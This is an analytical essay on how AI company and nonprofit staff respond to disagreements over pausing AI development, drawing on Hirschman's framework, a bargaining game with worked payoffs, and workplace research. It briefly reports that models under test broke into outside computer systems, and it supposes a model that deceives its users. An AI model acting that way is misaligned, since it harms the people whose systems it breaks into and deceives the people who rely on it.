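# Exit, voice and loyalty among AI staff who disagree about pausing development

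## What do exit, voice and loyalty mean, and what would a pause be?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), stayed in the job. Hubinger nonetheless replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

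In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1915–2012) analysed how people respond when a firm, an organization or a state gets worse, either by leaving (exit) or by objecting (voice). Scholars have since applied the book to emigration, political parties and employment. It also fits a current dispute at AI companies and AI safety nonprofits. Some staff think their organization is moving too fast or has the wrong position on pausing AI development, and they have to decide whether to quit, argue or keep quiet.

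### Hirschman's framework

The book grew out of a puzzle about trains. Public Books' *Listen Closely* traces it to Hirschman's field notes on a project in Nigeria, which he had visited for a study of the World Bank. The Nigerian railways did a bad job of carrying groundnuts from the north of the country to ports some 800 miles away. Trucks competed for the same freight, although trains should have had the advantage over that distance. Textbook economics predicts that losing customers will force a railway to improve, but the Nigerian railways did not.

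Hirschman's explanation was that the state covered the railways' losses, so shippers who switched to trucks did the managers little harm, and that these shippers were the ones with the most to complain about. Once they had gone, hardly anyone was left to press the managers or the government to fix the trains. If the railways had been a monopoly, the same shippers would have had to keep using them and would probably have complained a great deal.

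*Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), a dictionary entry, defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. For an employee, exit means leaving an organization in objection to what it does, and voice means trying to change what it does by objecting, either internally or in public. Managers can learn more from voice because an objector can explain what is wrong, whereas an unexplained resignation shows them only that something is. A person can use both at once, as Coxon did by resigning and publishing the reasons.

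Loyalty is an attachment to the organization that makes a member slower to leave. Hirschman was interested in it mainly for its effect on voice. Members who are reluctant to leave have time and a motive to argue, and managers have some reason to listen if they think even a loyal member might eventually leave.

### Why the people who care most may leave first

When a shop raises its prices, the first customers to leave are usually those who valued the product least, since they were barely willing to pay the old price. Hirschman saw that when quality falls, the first to leave can be those who valued it most, and his example was a public school that gets worse. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a private school nearby charges $3,000 a year, and that one family would pay $5,000 to spare its child the decline while another would pay $500. Only the first family moves its child. The public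 school then loses the parents best able to point out what went wrong, and it has no financial incentive to change. Hirschman wrote that in cases like this a "tight monopoly could be preferable", at least for the school, because those parents would have to stay and would keep complaining.

An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. If the researchers who worry most about safety are also the most willing to resign, each departure leaves a staff that is slightly less worried on average, with fewer people to support the next objection.

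It is hard to know how far this has happened. Hirschman's argument requires that people who leave have somewhere better to go, and a researcher who thinks every leading company is behaving recklessly has no safer competitor to join. Coxon left the industry altogether, The Next Web reported. Some testimony also suggests that plenty of worried people remain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one employee's impression, given in a personal capacity, but one would expect the reverse if the company had already lost most of its worried staff.

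Hirschman also saw that when a good affects everyone, people can't fully escape it by leaving the organization that produces it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among the public school's graduates. A researcher who quits an AI company remains exposed to whatever its models do. Hirschman thought this gives members a real reason to stay and fight, even as things get worse, and that those who leave may keep fighting from outside. He also thought this reason could become an excuse. He had in mind officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who disagreed with the Vietnam War but kept their posts, telling themselves they were preventing something worse.

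### What later work changed

In the 1970 book, Hirschman argued that the easier it is to leave (exit), the less people complain (voice). He pointed to Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile, where they would cause less trouble. The evidence since then is mixed. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo showed that in theory competition could either increase or reduce complaints, but they found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture in data on local telephone customers. Research on public services, however, has found no effect of the number of alternative providers on how much users complain.

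Exit sometimes prompts voice. Hirschman acknowledged this in 1993, writing about East Germany, where the mass departures of 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Something similar happened on a tiny scale after Coxon resigned, when Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed parts of what he had said.

Hirschman also came to think that the book had underrated voice. In a later article, *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally free of any burden, unless loyalty was present, and voice as demanding time, effort and perhaps money. But the burden of voice can become a benefit, for instance when people find taking part in a cause worthwhile in itself.

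Exit is less likely to be free for employees than for customers, because someone who quits a job gives up a salary and sometimes a stake in the company. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Employees also have to raise objections with the people who set their pay and assign their work, and those people may see an objection as disloyal. A loyal employee may therefore say nothing, whereas Hirschman expected loyalty to make customers more likely to speak up.

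Later writers added two responses to cover such cases. In 1982 the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and colleagues introduced neglect, in which a person stays but stops trying. Workplace researchers also write about silence, which means staying and withholding an objection. A researcher who thinks the next model is unsafe but tells nobody is being silent. If the researcher also stops checking test results carefully, that is neglect as well, and in safety work it could be worse than resigning. Silence is hard to study because a silent objector looks the same as a contented colleague, and counts of resignations and signatures leave silent objectors out.

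Public Books identifies a more basic assumption of Hirschman's, made in the optimism of the 1960s, that firms and governments would heed what they heard. Staff at AI companies may speak up without their employers listening. It is also hard to judge whether the companies are listening without knowing what the objectors want, and people who ask for "a pause" want quite different things.

### What people mean by a pause

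In a pause, one or more companies stop training or releasing more capable AI models. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and release makes the model available to customers. Pacing is a broader term that means deliberately controlling how fast AI capability grows, with or without a halt. People use the word "pause" for at least five separate demands.

A pause could mean that one company stops alone. Anthropic, for example, might train no new models for a year while OpenAI and Google continue. The obvious objection is that the company would give up its lead to competitors who may be less careful. Short, partial halts do happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after models they were testing broke into outside computer systems. Accounts differ on how much they paused. Nolan describes steps to pause training, whereas MPR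 News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions only a pause in "some evaluations", the tests that companies run on their models, which would be a much smaller halt.

*A company stops if its models cross a safety threshold.* The company commits to this in advance. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company cannot yet prevent that use, it trains nothing more capable until it can. Companies publish commitments like this in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they need before they train or release a more capable model. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it had made without waiting for its rivals.

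*Several developers slow down together.* The leading American and Chinese companies might agree that for one year none of them will use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train a model, and let inspectors check. Governments could also impose such a limit. This demand differs from a call for one company to stop, though the two are easy to confuse. In *evhub's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger told readers they were welcome to reply that "Anthropic should just shut down", but that he had heard it before and did not find it very useful. One reader suggested instead that Anthropic call on policymakers to "stop, delay or hinder" the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Another wanted Anthropic to ask policymakers simply to stop AGI development. Anthropic could do what either reader asked while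 continuing to train models.

*Somebody builds the means to slow down later.* One example would be a reliable way for American and Chinese inspectors to confirm that a data centre in the other country had halted a training run. Nolan reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies (those that build the most capable models of their time) signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The request stems from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems and progress could become too fast for people to supervise. An employee can want such tools without wanting anyone to use them yet.

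*A company withholds a release while training continues.* For example, it might find in tests that a finished model deceives its users, and keep that model from customers while it trains the successor. Customers would see a pause, but the capability inside the company would keep growing. Releasing a model and training the next one are separate decisions. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model at the time. A freeze on releases would not have stopped that training run.

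Objectors have to persuade different people depending on which of these they want. A chief executive can stop the company's own training, keep to a threshold or hold back a release. No chief executive alone can bring about a slowdown by several developers, so the most that employees can win from their own company is support for one.

People who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy, partly because they expect the danger at different times. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low but gave the 10% figure for the future. Someone who believes both has a stronger case for thresholds, or for tools to slow down later, than for stopping every training run now.

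### Dissent in the other direction

Some staff think their organization is too cautious. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had worked on, and founded Character.AI. Hirschman's reasoning also applies to staff who want to move faster. When they leave, the staff who remain are more cautious on average, but the industry may have gained a faster competitor.

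Some people who oppose a pause care just as much about safety as those who want one. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the risks well but kept going because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would. If they are right, a halt by Anthropic alone would make the world more dangerous. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when these models go wrong. If more powerful models do follow intentions better, delaying them has a safety downside too. A procedure for handling dissent about pace therefore has to work for employees who want to speed up as well as for those who want to stop.

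### The organizations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the two companies with the most public disputes of this kind. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, began with an exit. Its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading companies, as MPR News notes. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, also develops AI models, and some of its employees signed the July letter.

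The nonprofits include funders, research groups and campaign groups. Funders pay for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety; the best known is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Research groups study the risks, and some of them, such as METR, test the companies' models. Campaign groups such as PauseAI argue in public for a halt. People move between these organizations and the companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, explains one such move, by a researcher who had joined the funder in 2019 and later led one of its teams. The researcher shared the text with the communications staff of both employers before publishing it.

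## When can an employee's objection change an employer's decision?

Hirschman described exit, voice and loyalty informally and did not work out exactly when voice succeeds. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the framework into a game between a government and a citizen who has lost something to it, for instance through a tax rise. The game also fits an AI company and one of its researchers. The company has decided to train a more capable model, the researcher thinks it should slow down, and each has to consider what the other will do.

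### The game

The researcher moves first and can leave, stay quiet or object. Leaving or staying quiet ends the game. If the researcher objects, the company either slows down or ignores the objection. If the company ignores it, the researcher then chooses between leaving and staying.

Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean staying quiet, putting up with the change and carrying on as before. They don't assume that people feel any attachment, so "silence" is the better word in a workplace.

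The payoffs depend on three numbers. Leaving is worth *e* to the researcher, which can be negative, and staying while nothing changes is worth 0. Objecting lowers the researcher's payoff by *c*, because it takes effort and may harm their standing with managers. Keeping the researcher is worth *L* to the company. The slowdown is worth 1 to the researcher, and continuing without it is worth 1 to the company.

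| What happens | Researcher gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher leaves without objecting | *e* | 1 |
| Researcher stays quiet | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Researcher objects, company yields | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| Researcher objects, company ignores it, researcher leaves | *e* − *c* | 1 |
| Researcher objects, company ignores it, researcher stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

To solve a game like this, one works backwards from the last move, when the researcher chooses between leaving and staying. The researcher has already incurred *c* by then, so it doesn't affect the choice. The researcher leaves if *e* is above 0 and otherwise stays.

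The company can foresee this. If *e* is 0 or less, the researcher will stay whatever happens, so the company ignores the objection and gets 1 + *L* instead of the *L* it would get by yielding. If *e* is above 0, the researcher will leave if ignored. The company then gets 1 by ignoring the objection and *L* by yielding, so it yields only if *L* is above 1.

An objection therefore succeeds only if the threat to leave is credible (*e* above 0) and the company needs the researcher more than it gains from carrying on (*L* above 1). The researcher can work this out too, and so objects only when there is a prospect of winning.

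### Some worked cases

Let *c* be 0.3 throughout. Suppose that a researcher runs a project nobody else at the company can run, so *L* is 1.5, and has a reasonable job waiting at a university, so *e* is 0.2. If the researcher objects, the company gets 1.5 by yielding and 1 by refusing, so it yields. The researcher therefore objects, because doing so yields 0.7, compared with 0.2 from leaving and 0 from staying silent.

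Now suppose the company could manage fairly well without this person, and *L* is only 0.4. The company would get 0.4 by yielding and 1 by refusing, so it would refuse. The researcher would end up with −0.1 by objecting and then leaving, but 0.2 by leaving straight away. The researcher therefore leaves without objecting, and the managers may never learn why.

Finally, suppose *e* is −0.5, perhaps because the researcher would forfeit unvested shares (those not yet the employee's to keep). The company's need for the researcher no longer gives the researcher leverage. Even if *L* is 1.5, the company gets 2.5 by ignoring the objection, because it knows the researcher will stay. The researcher would get −0.5 by leaving and −0.3 by objecting, so the best choice is to stay silent and get 0.

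A very good alternative can also lead an employee to leave without objecting. If *L* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.8, the researcher could object and win, but that would be worth 0.7 to them, while leaving is worth 0.8. The company loses someone whose objection would have changed its decision. Clark and colleagues see the same loss in Hirschman's example of the public school.

Hirschman thought people often decide whether to leave by judging how well voice might work. Clark and colleagues think this is backwards, since in their game voice works only because the objector might leave. But they reject the common view that being able to leave is enough to give someone power. For example, the researcher with an *L* of 0.4 can leave at any time but still can't change the employer's decision.

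### Why resignations and silence are hard to interpret

In the game, anyone who resigns must have an *e* above 0. Coxon's first shares were two months from vesting, so leaving must have been worth more to Coxon than staying to collect them. But the resignation doesn't show that Anthropic would have refused to change its decision. People also resign from companies that would have given way, if objecting is unpleasant enough or the alternative is good enough.

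It is just as hard to tell from silence how much a company needs its staff. A company can ignore staff who can't afford to leave, even if it would be in serious trouble without them. Clark and colleagues interpret the East German protests of 1989 this way. Most observers had thought the government did not depend much on its citizens, but its decision to give in and open the Berlin Wall showed that it had needed them all along.

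Employees with the most influence may never have to object. In a longer version of the game, Clark and colleagues let the government decide at the start whether to take anything from the citizen. A government that needs the citizen, and knows the citizen can leave, takes nothing. An AI company might likewise drop a plan for a faster training schedule because its managers expect half a team to quit over it. Outsiders wouldn't hear about the plan, so a list of known disputes would omit some of the cases in which staff had the most influence.

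The game does not require the objector to be right, as Clark and colleagues point out. A researcher who wants the company to go faster has the same kind of leverage, and possibly more. They can join a competitor or start one, as Shazeer and De Freitas did, while a worried researcher may find no safer company to join. If *e* is usually higher for impatient staff than for worried staff, companies have more reason to give way to the impatient.

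### When the players are unsure

In the model so far, no researcher objects in vain, because objecting takes effort and anyone who expects a refusal doesn't bother. Real employees often object in vain, which Clark and colleagues explain by assuming that objectors don't know how much the other side needs them.

If *c* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2, a researcher who objects gets 0.7 if the company yields and −0.1 if it refuses. Leaving at once guarantees 0.2. Objecting is better on average if its chance of success is above *c* / (1 − *e*), which is 37.5% here. If *c* falls to 0.1, a chance above 12.5% is enough. Making it easier to object should therefore lead staff to raise objections they had thought too unlikely to succeed.

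The company may also be unsure whether the researcher would really leave. Suppose *L* is 1.5. Ignoring the objection gives the company 1 if the researcher leaves and 2.5 if the researcher stays, compared with 1.5 for yielding. It should yield if it thinks the chance of a departure is above two thirds. A researcher who would not leave may therefore get their way by appearing willing to, and Clark and colleagues advise such people not to reveal that they would stay. Hiding this is harder for an employee than for a citizen, because the employer knows the salary and the vesting dates. But the employer can't easily tell how much a bad conscience about staying would matter to the researcher compared with that money.

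### A danger that nobody can leave behind

The game fits some parts of the dispute over AI badly, partly because AI that kills everyone would be what Hirschman called a public evil, which a researcher can't escape by resigning.

This affects *e*. If the danger is about the same whether the researcher stays or goes, it drops out of the comparison. The researcher then weighs a clearer conscience, freedom to speak and whatever other work is available against lost pay, colleagues and influence. For many people *e* will be below 0, and in the game they stay silent.

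Hirschman, by contrast, thought such people had a reason to stay and fight. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about why things got worse. Hirschman was thinking of lapses that managers would want to correct if they knew about them. Clark and colleagues assume the government chose the policy deliberately and will reverse it only to avoid a loss.

An AI company can have both kinds of problem. If a researcher finds that a mistake in a safety test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the managers will probably want to know, and the researcher needn't threaten to resign. It's different if the researcher tells the chief executive that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might kill everyone. Coxon told Mills that serious leaders in the industry are already on record about possible human extinction. They have heard the argument and decided to continue,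 so repeating it is unlikely to change much without new evidence or pressure.

Employees can also put pressure on an employer as a group. The company might easily manage without one researcher but not without a hundred. Whether a hundred would actually leave depends partly on how scarce researchers are. People who see no way out individually have more reason to organize, but Clark and colleagues treat a group of citizens as a single player and set aside the difficulty of getting its members to act together.

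A researcher the company could do without can also gain leverage from the prospect of a public resignation. In the basic game, a company that lets a researcher go loses only *L*. Suppose the researcher would also explain the resignation publicly, doing the company damage worth *d* with customers or regulators. The company now yields if *L* + *d* exceeds 1. A researcher with an *L* of 0.4, who could not have changed the decision in the basic game, can now do so if *d* is above 0.6.

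However, when an employee privately threatens to resign, it is hard for a manager to know *d* in advance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributed the difference largely to timing, because public opposition to data centres had grown in between, and noted that chance can also decide which posts spread.

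### What a slowdown is worth if rivals carry on

The game also assumes that the researcher gains as much from a slowdown as the company gives up. That is reasonable for a tax, where the government receives what the citizen pays, but much less so for a slowdown by one AI company, because the world may be hardly any safer if its rivals carry on.

Suppose the researcher gains only 0.2 from a slowdown by one company and loses 0.3 by objecting. The researcher would then be better off staying silent, even if the objection were certain to succeed. The company may also have more to lose than before, since rivals could take its customers while it waits. A researcher can therefore be very frightened of AI and still have little reason to argue for a halt by one company.

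How far this applies depends on what rivals would do, and managers may be too pessimistic about that. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but Coxon expected the pressure to lead to skipped steps in oversight. Coxon also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If some rivals would slow down too, a halt by one company is worth more than its managers think.

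The researcher can also ask for less. A company yields to a credible threat when *L* is greater than its loss from agreeing to the demand. A researcher with an *L* of 0.4 can't win a long halt that would make the company lose 1, but could win a short delay for extra tests that would make it lose 0.2. If *c* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2, asking for the delay makes sense if the researcher values it at more than 0.5. Demands are therefore most likely to succeed when they cause the company little loss and matter a lot to the person making them.

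Sometimes managers agree with the objector. Lichtenberg reported that the signers of the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Managers who share the worry may still feel unable to stop development because they are competing with other companies.

In an invented example, two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

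Now suppose that staff at both companies would leave if their employer raced, and that their departure would reduce its payoff by 1.5. Each company would then do better by slowing down, so both slow down and get 3. Executives who are worried about the race might be better off if their staff pushed them to slow down, as long as their rival's staff pushed equally hard. If only one company's staff did so, that company would slow down alone and get 1. Staff at competing companies therefore have a reason to act at the same time.

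### If someone less worried takes the job

Worried employees may also stay because they expect the company to replace them with people who care less. This argument is strongest for jobs in which one person's judgement affects safety, such as deciding whether a test result is alarming enough to delay a release. In 2024, 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* recommended some jobs at these companies because much important safety, governance and security work happens there. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, hoped to help design the character of the company's Claude models. He thought this might be the best way to help with the arrival of advanced AI, but he wasn't confident of it.

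If the company can easily replace an employee, *L* is low, and it has little reason to give way when the employee objects. If it can't, the employee's departure would hurt the company and might slow it down. An employee who stays because the company would soon fill the post should therefore expect to have influence mainly by doing the job well, and much less by threatening to leave.

Staying also helps only to the extent that the worried employee would act differently from a replacement. If both would approve the same 19 out of 20 model releases, staying can help only with the remaining release, and only if the employee objects to it.

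(The reverse is true for someone whose job is simply to make models more capable. If the company can find an equally good engineer the next day, leaving won't slow it down, but staying doesn't make it any safer either.)

### The effectiveness trap

Employees who keep quiet usually mean to speak up when it matters most. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this way of thinking keep officials who doubted the Vietnam War from objecting or resigning. He called it the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968).

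The officials used the word "effectiveness" for the combination of training, style and connections that made colleagues take a person seriously. Someone who objected too often, or at the wrong moment, could lose it. Officials therefore gave way on the current issue to keep their influence over later ones, and they could reason the same way when those arose. According to Thomson, even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

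In the game, lost influence is part of *c*. People with more influence risk more by objecting, so a promotion can make them quieter. A researcher at an AI company might stay silent about this year's model to keep a say over next year's more dangerous one. That could be the right decision, particularly for someone who thinks the present risk is low. But as long as models keep improving, the next one will always look like a better occasion to object, and the researcher could keep waiting until it is too late.

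Thomson also described how superiors kept officials who spoke up comfortable. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to make the case against escalation. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having made the case and that the others felt good about having listened, but the war kept growing. Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson himself enjoyed being a senior official's "favorite dove".

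Ball could object with little penalty, but his objections made little difference. We would expect this from the game, because *c* affects whether the researcher objects but not whether the company yields, which depends on *e* and *L*. An employer can therefore make dissent easy and still ignore it. Thomson did allow that things might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. This is one insider's recollection, and nobody can say what an earlier resignation would have achieved.

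The government also often had its doubters calm critics of the war, since they understood the critics' worries. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of the working day on this. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An employee well known for their worries could similarly help an AI company by reassuring regulators and new recruits. That would raise *L*, and give the employee some leverage, but only if managers believed that the employee might leave.

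Staying did not guarantee a say in decisions either. Thomson wrote that as Vietnam became more important, senior generalists took over from the specialists, and energetic "can-do guys" replaced experts who had become pessimistic. An employee who keeps quiet to protect future influence may lose it anyway.

Thomson understood that there was also a serious case for staying. An official who stayed might prevent a few bad things and perhaps bring about a few good ones, while an American official who resigned had no seat in a parliament from which to keep arguing. People who leave AI companies also lose access. They no longer see test results for unreleased models, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly because the models change so fast. They may also need someone inside the company to back them up, since an outsider can't confirm their account with the same authority. Lichtenberg reported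 that after Coxon resigned, Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Benton's comment also shows that staff can stay without keeping quiet. In the basic game, nobody who intends to stay objects, since objecting lowers their payoff by *c* and achieves nothing. One explanation is that some people find speaking out worthwhile in itself, as Hirschman later argued, which would make *c* negative. Another is that they are mainly addressing someone other than their employer. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A government could slow all the companies in its territory at once, which no single employer can do, but the game does not include a government.

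An employee who stays to keep their access can guard against the trap by deciding in advance what to use that access for. They might write down which test result or broken commitment would be bad enough to object to or resign over, and show the note to a friend who will ask about it later.

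## What have studies of other workplaces found about dissent?

Researchers have tested Hirschman's ideas in telephone companies, trucking firms, restaurants and garment factories. They have mostly measured whether people quit or spoke up, and less often whether the employer then did what the objector wanted, which matters more in a dispute about pausing AI.

### Complaint procedures and quitting

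If voice is an alternative to exit, people who have a good way to complain should quit less. Freeman (1980), in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, tested this on American trade unions, which bargain for their members and nearly always secure a formal grievance procedure. In survey data from 1968 to 1974, 5.8% of union workers quit in an average year, compared with 9.0% of other workers. Unions also raise wages, so Freeman controlled for pay, age, schooling and occupation, and still found a gap of just under 4 percentage points.

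To test whether steadier people simply end up in unionized jobs, Freeman compared the same people in and out of union jobs. He concluded that the union job itself made them less likely to quit. The gap in quitting between union and nonunion workers was widest among those who disliked their jobs (8.1 points, against 4.8 among the most satisfied), which is consistent with unhappy workers trying the grievance procedure before leaving.

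Later studies disagree about whether voice or pay explains why unionized workplaces have fewer quits. *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention* (Delery, Gupta and colleagues) found that unionized trucking companies had lower quit rates, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after accounting for pay and benefits. Voice procedures did not explain any further difference in quit rates. *Employee Voice, Human Resource Practices, and Quit Rates* (Batt, Colvin and Keefe, 2002) used a 1998 survey of telecommunications workplaces and found that unions predicted fewer quits even after controlling for pay, as did teams that managed their own work. Non-union dispute procedures had no apparent link with quitting.

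An AI company's internal hotline is more like those non-union procedures than like a union. Freeman suggested that management may struggle to create voice by itself because workers fear retaliation and have no power over decisions. In the 1920s many American firms set up schemes to represent employees, and many of the schemes failed for these reasons.

Even a strong grievance procedure may not cover an objection to what the company does. Freeman reported that 57% of the grievance clauses in union contracts were limited to disputes about the contract. Under such a clause, a worker could contest a missed promotion but could not argue that the factory should make something else.

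### Being heard without changing anything

Freeman pointed out that a grievance procedure reduces quitting partly by making people wait for an answer, so a fall in resignations doesn't show that complaints are succeeding. If workers stay ten years on average, about 10% leave each year. If each worker spends an extra half-year pursuing a complaint before leaving, the rate falls to about 9.5%, even if every complaint fails.

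Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022), in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, ran a randomized experiment at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. In June 2016 the company raised monthly pay by about $6, but workers had expected about $23. The company then invited about half of 1,871 workers, chosen at random, to answer a confidential survey about their jobs, pay and supervisors. Over the next five months, the invited workers were 20% less likely to quit than the others. A pay rise of $30 a month, on an average salary of about $104, was associated with a similar reduction. The survey had the largest effect on the workers who were most disappointed by the pay rise.

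Managers did not see the results until the experiment was over, so they can't have kept these workers by acting on their answers. The workers may have stayed because they liked being asked or hoped that improvements would follow. The result is somewhat fragile, because the overall effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant without controls such as length of service.

An AI company that surveyed its staff about the pace of development might likewise have fewer resignations without slowing down. Its managers could then wrongly conclude that employees had been persuaded, when they had only become calmer. But people disappointed about pay can hope for a better rise next year, and someone who thinks the next model may be catastrophic has less reason to be patient.

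Speaking up can also be a step towards leaving. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods and found that the relationship between voice and exit depended on whether managers seemed able and willing to make changes. A restaurant manager can often change a shift pattern, but even a sympathetic team leader at an AI company can't cancel a training run, so encouraging staff to raise a pause with team leaders may only show them that speaking up is hopeless.

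### Why people keep quiet

In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted at work. They first interviewed staff at a large corporation, who were reluctant to make even suggestions that would have helped the company, then used surveys to see how widely people held the same beliefs. A reader's summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of these beliefs, which helped explain silence beyond what other factors could.

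An objection to the pace of AI development runs into all five:

- *The boss will take it personally.* People assume that a manager identifies with the practice they want to criticize. A chief executive who founded the company to build advanced AI very probably does.
- *You need solid data or a solution.* A researcher may have neither proof that the next model is dangerous nor a plan for what rivals should do.
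- *Don't go over your boss's head.* The immediate boss usually can't change the company's strategy, so the researcher has to.
- *Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.* Objecting at a company-wide meeting, where the executives are present, may do exactly that.
- *Speaking up will hurt your career.* The researcher may want to work on the very project they are objecting to.

These beliefs may be wrong about a particular manager, but an employee who never speaks up won't find out. Leaders above the immediate boss also shape them. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at a large American technology company. When explaining their beliefs about speaking up, people mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. A friendly team leader may therefore be unable to reassure someone who has heard that a vice-president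 punished a critic.

People are also more hesitant to speak up about matters outside their own work. *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* (Burris, Klinghoffer and McCune, 2020) reported that relatively few employees consistently told their managers what they thought about issues beyond the scope of their jobs. Deciding whether to train the next model is beyond the scope of most jobs at an AI company.

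### How managers respond

The management researcher Ethan Burris distinguished between challenging voice, which tries to change how an organization does things, and supportive voice, which defends it. The Institute for PR's *Topic: Upward Communication* summarizes three studies he published on the difference in 2012. In data from 281 restaurants, people who used supportive voice got better performance ratings, while those who used challenging voice more often got worse ones.

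That could just mean weaker employees complain more. So in the second study, Burris asked 45 business students and professionals to play the manager and read what an employee had said. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less likely to accept their ideas. The third study put 204 undergraduates into teams of four to plan supplies for a chain of bookshops, and leaders again gave challengers less support and lower ratings. Students playing managers have little at stake, so the experiments can't show how large the penalty is in a real company.

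Asking for a pause and asking a cautious company to speed up are both challenging voice, and people on either side should expect managers to rate them lower for it.

A good relationship with a manager may not help employees who dissent. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research that observed both employees and their managers. Employees who were close to their leaders did not raise more concerns about risk, and leaders were not more receptive to their concerns, though the researchers had expected both. A safety researcher who has spent years earning an executive's trust may therefore find that this trust helps less than expected when they object.

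Choosing the right listener seems to help. INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* reported that when employees took problems to bosses with the authority and resources to act, implementation of ideas and subsequent sales performance rose by 12% to 15%. The study concerned ideas that a boss could put into practice, but a boss at one AI developer could not carry out a slowdown across several.

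### Why objections to strategy are the hardest to win

These studies suggest that employees should find arguments about strategy harder to win than arguments about pay or faulty processes, though none of them compares how often employees win each kind.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company complains that the weekend rota is unfair. A team leader can change it the same week. If a tester finds a bug that makes a safety test too easy to pass, the tester can demonstrate the bug by running the test again. But a researcher who says the company should not train its next model has to persuade the chief executive or the board, and has no comparable demonstration to offer.

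The people who can grant the researcher's request also chose the strategy. The MIT Sloan Management Review article observed that leaders can feel threatened by proposals to change things they helped create or are responsible for. Fixing a rota costs almost nothing, but halting training for a year could lose the company its customers. Many of the researcher's colleagues joined to build such models and may see the objection as an attack on their own choice.

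Whistleblowers can point to a rule against what they report, but reporting wrongdoing still often goes badly for them. POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* cites a 2010 survey of American federal employees in which about a third of those who felt they had been identified as the source of a report also perceived threats or reprisals. Some may have blamed the report for a setback that had another cause. The survey concerned misconduct that agencies officially want to hear about, whereas training a more capable model is usually legal, so someone who objects to it can't ordinarily accuse the company of breaking a rule.

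The exception is when the company has made a commitment. If its safety framework requires a test before training continues, a researcher can object that nobody has run the test. Part of the dispute about strategy then becomes a dispute about procedure, which should be easier to win, though the company may change the framework in response.

### Protest among technology workers

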